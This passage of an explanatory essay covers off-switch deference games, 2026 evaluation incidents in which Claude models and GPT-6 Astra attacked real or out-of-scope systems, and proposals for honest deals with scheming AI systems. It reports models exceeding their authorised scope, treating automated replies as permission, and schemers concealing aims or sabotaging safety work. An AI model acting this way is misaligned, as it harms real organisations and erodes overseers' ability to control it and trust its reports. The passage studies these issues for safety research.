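Both off-switch models assume that the operator and the agent have the same payoffs. If their payoffs differ, the agent may have no reason to wait. In the earlier example with U equal to 10 or −20, waiting gains the agent 4 points because the operator prevents a loss of 20 one time in five. Suppose training has led the agent to count only a fifth of that loss, so that waiting gains it 0.8 points. If asking also reduces its payoff by 1 point, perhaps through lost time, it will act at once. Garber and colleagues note that the main results of the original game hold only if asking for feedback does not reduce the payoff.

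In the models, the game is also common knowledge, including what each party can observe and do. Requests and answers always arrive, and the best plans assume that each party knows the other's plan.

Garber and colleagues relax part of this assumption by considering an operator who draws no conclusions from being asked. Their surprising results about deference still hold. In the File Deletion game, for instance, such an operator would give the same answers. But giving this operator more information can now lower the average payoff, so an agent might have a reason to withhold it.

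Failing to share a plan can do more damage. In a game that Garber and colleagues describe for a different purpose, the operator and the agent each see a number, 1 or 2, with all four combinations equally likely. Acting is worth 2 if the numbers differ and −1 if they match. One of the best plans is for the agent to act when it sees 1 and ask when it sees 2, and for the operator to approve only on seeing 1. This plan averages 3/4. Swapping 1 and 2 in both their rules gives an equally good plan.

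A short calculation that goes beyond the paper's shows that the agent and operator average 0 if they follow different plans, the same as if the operator had left the agent off. An agent that never asks averages 1/2. The agent should therefore ask only if it is more than 2/3 confident that the operator is following the matching plan. Deferring to the operator in this game is a coordination problem with a threshold, even though both parties want the same thing and the operator is rational.

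### Mistaking real systems for an exercise

In 2026, several AI systems went beyond what their testers had intended. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, first reported its cases in July. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) followed a review of 141,006 test runs. In each incident, a Claude model had to find hidden information by breaking into a fictional company's computers. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the tests, and it broke into the systems of real organisations.

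Neither Anthropic nor its partner knew about the open connection, so the testers and the model began with something like a false common belief. The model had received the instructions intact, and repeating them would only have strengthened that belief. The instructions also set no limits on where the model could search, so it had to guess which systems were part of the exercise.

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to the faulty set-up and to the models' false belief that everything they could reach was simulated. In September, after a closer investigation that also covered a fourth incident, it withdrew part of this explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they had written. It now found biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and recklessness in pursuing the task.

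To separate misunderstanding from disregard, the investigators reran the models from points in the original transcripts with altered evidence. This is a sensible test because a model that has misunderstood should change course when it gets the missing fact, while one that disregards its limits may not.

| Model | How it described the target | What happened when the evidence changed |
|---|---|---|
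| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that was part of the exercise | It attacked much less often when it saw signs that nobody had authorised the attack |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Part of a simulation | Clearer signs of a real environment made little difference; it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |
| An internal research model | Part of a replica of the internet | It stopped on realising that the target was real, but continued in most reruns |

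Opus 4.7 is the most likely to have misunderstood. It knew the company was real but assumed the testers had included it, partly because the company had the same name as the fictional target. Even so, Opus 4.7 almost never checked this assumption.

Mythos 5's behaviour is harder to excuse. It published a harmful software package that 15 real systems installed. The model could evidently interpret the evidence that the environment was real, because separate copies were much more likely to recognise a real system when investigators showed them the same evidence piece by piece, without the history of the task. Mythos 5 also noted several times that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated, but this did not show that the step would be harmless. By the earlier formula, even an agent that is 90% sure it is in a simulation should act only if the harm in the real case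 is less than nine times the benefit.

These are mostly Anthropic's judgements about its own models, although it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such an action only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for real systems.

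### Permission that nobody gave

*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports tests of whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would stay within its authorised scope. Other language models simulated the entire environment. A supply-chain attack reaches its target by tampering with software that the target relies on. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

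Unlike the earlier models in the test, Astra often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when its reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated. A reply that the model would get whatever it proposed is no evidence that the testers agree.

A model that takes "use your best judgement" for a considered answer from a person may have misunderstood. Misunderstanding is a weaker explanation once the model has recognised the reply as automated, and weaker still for some of Astra's other behaviour. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on something else. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model sometimes reasoned that an action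 was out of scope and then took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or that nobody had expressly forbidden it. If that reasoning reflects how the model reached its decision, Astra understood the instructions and disregarded them.

One reason for caution is that AISI had switched off the safeguards OpenAI normally uses to block such attacks. AISI considers the main limitation to be that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. A model's written reasoning is also an imperfect guide to why it acts, as Anthropic found with its own models.

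OpenAI later shelved a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it did not stay within scope reliably enough. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model could carry on with a task without asking the user's permission, but it had also become better at finishing tasks instead of giving up early. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to balance staying in scope with pushing through obstacles. An agent may stall if it asks about everything, like the generals waiting for another reply, but it will sometimes exceed its authority if it tries to solve every obstacle itself.

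Stating the scope more clearly should help an agent that has misunderstood it. Anthropic thinks its models probably would not have gone onto the internet if their instructions had said which systems were in scope. If an agent recognises a limit and proceeds anyway, the operator needs controls that work without the agent's cooperation. AISI suggests isolating and monitoring such systems, but warns that both may become less reliable as models get better at escaping isolation and harder to oversee.

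## Promises and bargains between developers and AI systems

If isolation and monitoring become less reliable, a developer (the company that trains an AI system) might still be able to give the system a reason to cooperate. *Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes offering deals to "schemers", AI systems that hide aims their developers didn't intend. It focuses on early schemers, which have at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future and which more capable systems will soon replace. Those successors may have quite different aims, so an early schemer might do better by trading with people than by helping its successors take power.

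The developer would donate money to a foundation that looks after the system's interests. In return, the system might demonstrate how it deceives people, stop sabotaging safety research or report security holes it had kept to itself. It could spend some of the money once the developer had verified part of its help. A third party would hold most of the money in escrow until investigators with better tools could check whether the system had kept its side of the deal.

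Paying an AI system makes sense only if the payment changes what the system does. Alexa Pan of Redwood Research explains in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* that the system doesn't need inner experiences for this, as long as it acts as if it can make deals. Belief is also defined by behavior here: a system believes an offer if it acts as though the offer is probably real.

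### What a deal requires

| Requirement | How it can fail | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The system understands the offer | It thinks any confession will earn the money, but the developer will pay only for evidence | Common ground |
| The system believes the offer | It takes a real offer for a test | Its evidence about the developer |
| Each side believes that the other believes the offer | The developer assumes that the system took the offer for a test, and doesn't rely on its cooperation | Common belief |
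| Both sides keep to the deal | The developer receives the evidence and doesn't pay | Enforcement |

Every deal depends on understanding and belief, but only some depend on what each side believes about the other's beliefs. If the system reveals a security hole, the developer can check that the hole exists without knowing what the system believed. But suppose the system agrees to stop sabotaging code in exchange for less strict code review. The developer should relax its reviews only if it is confident that the system believes the offer, and the system may not cooperate if it thinks the developer will keep treating it as a saboteur. This is a coordination problem like the database switch, and the two sides need something close to common belief in the offer.

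Keeping a promise is a different kind of problem, because once the system has revealed its secrets, the developer may do best by not paying. Common knowledge of the offer would not change this. If the developer's incentive not to pay were also common knowledge, the system would expect to go unpaid and would reveal nothing.

Redwood Research considers this commitment problem the main obstacle. It borrows the idea from James Fearon, a political scientist who argued in 1995 that rational states may go to war because they can't trust each other to honour a settlement. An AI system also can't take its developer to court, since the law doesn't treat it as a person. The foundation would partly make up for this. Its trustees would have a duty to represent the system's interests, so the system would mainly have to trust them instead of the developer. Redwood Research admits that it might be hard to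 bind the trustees legally.

By default, the system forgets the negotiation, while the developer keeps whatever it learned from it. Other copies of the system won't have heard of the deal. Redwood Research suggests adding a summary of the deal to their prompts or, probably better, training the system on documents about it.

### Telling an offer from a test

Developers often test AI systems in invented situations, for example to see whether a system would take an opportunity to escape its controls, because a real opportunity would be dangerous. Developers also control much of what a system reads, both in training and afterwards, so a system that receives an offer has little independent evidence that the offer is real. Claude Mythos 5 described real computers as part of a simulation, and a system could just as easily mistake a real offer for a test. Pan points out that developers have a particular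 incentive to fake offers, because a fake might trick a system into revealing its hidden aims.

Suppose an AI system receives 10 real offers from its developer and 990 tests that look exactly the same. The probability that any given offer is real is 0.01. Let G be the system's gain if it accepts and the developer pays, and L its loss if it reveals its secrets and isn't paid, perhaps because the developer then retrains it. Refusing is worth 0. The system should accept only if it thinks the probability of being paid is more than L/(L + G), which has the same form as the threshold for acting in a coordination game. At a probability of 0.01, the gain would have to be more than 99 times the loss.

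Suppose the developer puts a special mark on every real offer and, by mistake, on one test. Of the 11 marked offers, 10 are real, so the probability that a marked offer is real rises to 10/11, or about 0.91. If the developer always pays, the system should accept a marked offer as long as the loss is less than 10 times the gain.

| Tests that carry the mark | Probability that a marked offer is real | The system should accept if the loss is less than |
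|---|---|---|
| All 990 | 1% | 1/99 of the gain |
| 99 | 9% | About 1/10 of the gain |
| 10 | 50% | The gain |
| 1 | 91% | 10 times the gain |
| None | 100% | Any amount |

The mark is useful only if it almost never appears on a test. One employee who ran an automated test 1,000 times with the mark attached would bring the probability back down to about 1%.

Offering an AI system more money is a poor substitute for a mark that distinguishes real offers from tests. Redwood Research notes that a higher payment can make up for some doubt, but an implausibly high one may seem less credible. A test can promise any sum because nobody will have to pay it, so a very generous offer may be more likely to be a test.

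### Honesty marks and limits on deception

Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* makes three proposals, each of which would change a different number in the example.

The first is an "honesty string", a particular sequence of characters that works like the mark. The developer promises never to lie to a system in a conversation that contains the string, and filters the string out of messages from users and most employees. The developer can still invent situations in tests that don't contain the string. A digital signature is an alternative that only someone with a secret key can produce, but Redwood Research knows of no way for a language model to check one without outside software, which the developer could tamper with too.

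Under the second proposal, developers would stop faking the kinds of offer they may later want to make sincerely, such as payment for information about a system's aims. They could still stage fake opportunities to escape. Fewer tests would then look like offers. If 10 real offers were mixed with 10 such tests instead of 990, even an unmarked offer would be real half the time. Redwood Research admits that the boundary is vague, but applies the rule to past experiments. In one, which involved "sleeper agents" (models trained to conceal harmful behaviour), researchers put a model in a situation much like a negotiation and did nothing in return even when it confessed. Redwood Research recommends not running similar experiments without following through.

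The third proposal, compensation, reduces the loss. The developer promises to make up for harm that a system suffers by helping, especially if the developer had deceived it. In a hypothetical case where the loss is five times the gain, the system should accept only if it is at least 83% likely to be paid. If the developer reliably makes up 90% of the loss, this threshold falls to 33%. But the system also has to believe the developer's promise to compensate it. If it thinks the developer is only 50% likely to do so, the threshold is still 73%. Some losses are too large for any company to make up, such as Redwood Research's example of a system that passes up an 80% chance of taking over the world.

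Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns these proposals into rules for an imaginary company. The company would promise not to deceive any AI system in statements enclosed in "honesty tags". Only a few designated administrators could use the tags. The company would log every use, and a compliance officer would review the log and publish a report each quarter. It would also train its systems to distinguish the real tags from similar strings. The draft leaves open whether to publish the tags, which would give a system more evidence that the policy is real but make it easier for outsiders to misuse them.

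Forethought doesn't want systems to treat a missing tag as significant evidence of deception in normal circumstances. This makes sense for everyday instructions, most of which are sincere. But if a developer tags every real offer of a deal, an untagged offer can't be real, and the system should ignore it.

The draft allows two exceptions. False statements may appear between tags in the data for pre-training, the first stage of training on a large body of text, because that data should include genuine public discussions of the tags. The company may also lie between tags when testing a system that has to withstand every possible input, if it has trained the system not to trust the tags. According to Redwood Research, a developer must therefore choose, for each model, between testing it with every kind of lie and keeping the ability to communicate credibly with it.

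Forethought also considers versions of a system that don't know about the policy, which researchers sometimes need, for example to study a model that doesn't realise it is an AI. Such a version might believe a researcher who described a different honesty policy and then broke it. A system that knew about such experiments could reasonably wonder whether its own honesty policy was also invented. The draft therefore forbids deceptive offers of cooperation to these versions, except in the same all-input tests.

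### A public promise in the training data

Redwood Research and Forethought both want developers to announce their policies early, so that public discussion of the policies enters the training data of later systems. Information that all parties are certain to have beforehand can serve as a public event, meaning one that can't occur without everyone knowing it. A developer could train every new system on the policy and then question the system to check that it had learned the contents. The developer would then know that the system knew the policy, and the system could infer that the developer knew this.

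An AI system can know what the policy says without knowing that the developer really adopted it. Suppose the system can't tell two states apart. In one, the developer announced the policy and people discussed it online. In the other, the developer made up the announcement and the discussions and put them only in the training data. The system then doesn't know that the developer made a public promise, so the promise is not common knowledge. It can still be common p-belief, where p is the probability the system gives to the first state.

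The right value for that probability depends on how likely a dishonest developer would be to produce the same record. Suppose the system starts with a 50% probability that its developer has a real policy, and that a real policy always leaves a record. If a developer without one would forge a record 5% of the time, reading the record raises the probability to about 95%. If such a developer would always forge one, the probability stays at 50%.

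Redwood Research hopes that capable systems will recognise genuine discussions and realise how hard it would be to forge so many. A system could also search the internet for itself. The developer could pause it after each search and invent the results, but that may be harder than forging a fixed set of documents.

A developer can mislead a system more easily by leaving text out of the training data than by forging it. If it had broken some of its promises, it could remove every report of this, and the remaining text would be genuine but would give the system a false picture. Forethought's draft therefore has the company promise not to filter out examples of violations, and calls for it to include internal messages and logs about the tags where practical. However, the system would read this promise in data that the developer had selected, and a developer that deleted reports of its violations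 would have good reason to leave the promise in.

An AI system can't tell from its training data alone whether evidence of a broken promise has been removed, but it can consider how hard the breach would be to hide. Removing a widely reported scandal might mean removing a lot of ordinary news too, which could make the system less useful. A breach that only a few employees knew about would be much easier to hide. Forethought encourages employees to report violations and promises not to retaliate against them, which makes hiding a breach harder if the reports reach the system.

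Even an accurate record of a developer's promise doesn't show that the developer will keep it. But publicity helps with enforcement, because breaking a public promise is embarrassing and later systems may read about it.

### What Anthropic has said and tried

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (January 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and Anthropic uses it in training them. Anthropic writes that it cares about being honest with Claude but is still considering how to balance this against testing Claude in artificial scenarios. It hopes at least to find ways to help Claude "trust us when it counts", and thinks trusted communication in both directions would be useful. The passage states this aim without giving Claude a sign or rule for recognising when it counts.

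Anthropic makes a firmer commitment about its models' weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. It promises to preserve the weights of every model it has deployed for as long as the company exists, except in extreme cases such as a legal order to delete them. In its draft, Forethought asks for something similar so that a developer can compensate old systems later. Anthropic connects its commitment with Claude's possible wellbeing and doesn't present it as part of a deal.

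In the constitution, Anthropic also asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. A model that always did this would have less need to tell real offers from fake ones. But deals are for models that may not have adopted the values their developer intended, and developers can't count on those models to follow this instruction.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare, gave Claude 3 Opus the chance to object to tasks instead of deceiving the experimenters. In some versions, they also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. According to Transformer, Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated $4,000. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than offering to take its objections directly to Fish. The experiment therefore shows that a model may accept an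 honest offer, but not that the payment persuaded it.

An honest promise can easily get mixed up with an invented situation. In this case, the researchers kept their promise to donate, but the original prompt made false statements about how Anthropic trains its models. Fish explained the real situation when Claude asked for more information. Redwood Research recommends that future offers include a disclaimer that the developer will keep these specific commitments, even though other things the model has been told may be inaccurate.

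### Why a capable system might still refuse

One argument against deals between developers and AI systems is that a rational developer would never make an honest one. For any honest offer, the developer could stage a fake that looked the same to the system, get the same response, and keep the money. A capable system could follow this reasoning and would therefore refuse every offer, including honest ones. Marking honest offers doesn't solve this on its own, because the developer could mark a fake too.

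This argument assumes that a perfect fake is possible and costs less than a real deal. The system might ask for evidence that the developer hadn't prepared, such as confirmation from an outsider whose writing it knows well. Faking such evidence could cost the developer more than making a modest payment. A system that does useful AI research also needs fairly accurate beliefs about how well developers can deceive AI systems, and those beliefs may help it judge what the developer could have faked.

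The argument also assumes that the developer will never want to make another deal. A developer that hopes to trade with later systems has a reason not to cheat the first. But if it expects no more deals after the one with the highest stakes, concern for its reputation gives it little reason to keep its word. Payment in advance or an independent foundation would then matter more.

Even when nobody intends to cheat, several small doubts can combine into a large one. In the earlier example, a marked offer was real with probability 10/11. Suppose there is also a 90% chance that the system has understood the offer and an 80% chance that the developer will pay. If these chances are independent, the system has about a 65% chance of being paid. It should then accept only if the loss is less than 1.9 times the gain, compared with 10 times when the only doubt is whether the offer is real. However much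 the two sides trust each other, the deal also needs a developer with the authority to provide what the system wants and a system with something worth buying.

A better offer can make up for moderate doubts, but it may be easier to choose deals that raise fewer of them. If a developer immediately pays a small sum for a report of a security hole that it can verify right away, the system doesn't have to rely on a long-term promise, nor the developer on the system's good faith.

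The system might also break its side of a longer deal. If Anyone Builds It's *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* warns that an AI may not value honour just because keeping promises is useful to it, as it may not share human curiosity just because learning is useful. It might keep its promises only while doing so served its aims. Redwood Research's proposal doesn't rely on honour alone. It uses money in escrow to give the system a stake in a future that people still control, and so a reason to cooperate even when nobody can yet check its work. This reason is weaker for a system that expects to gain more by seizing power, so the proposal concentrates on early schemers.

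Paying AI systems to confess to scheming could encourage them to scheme. Transformer gives the example of a developer that offers $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming. A system might conclude that it should scheme, keep the evidence and sell it later. Redwood Research suggests paying only systems that really were scheming, so that others can't profit from false confessions, but then a system with nothing to confess earns nothing. A developer could reduce the problem by also paying for good behaviour after the deal, but it would need some way to check that behaviour.
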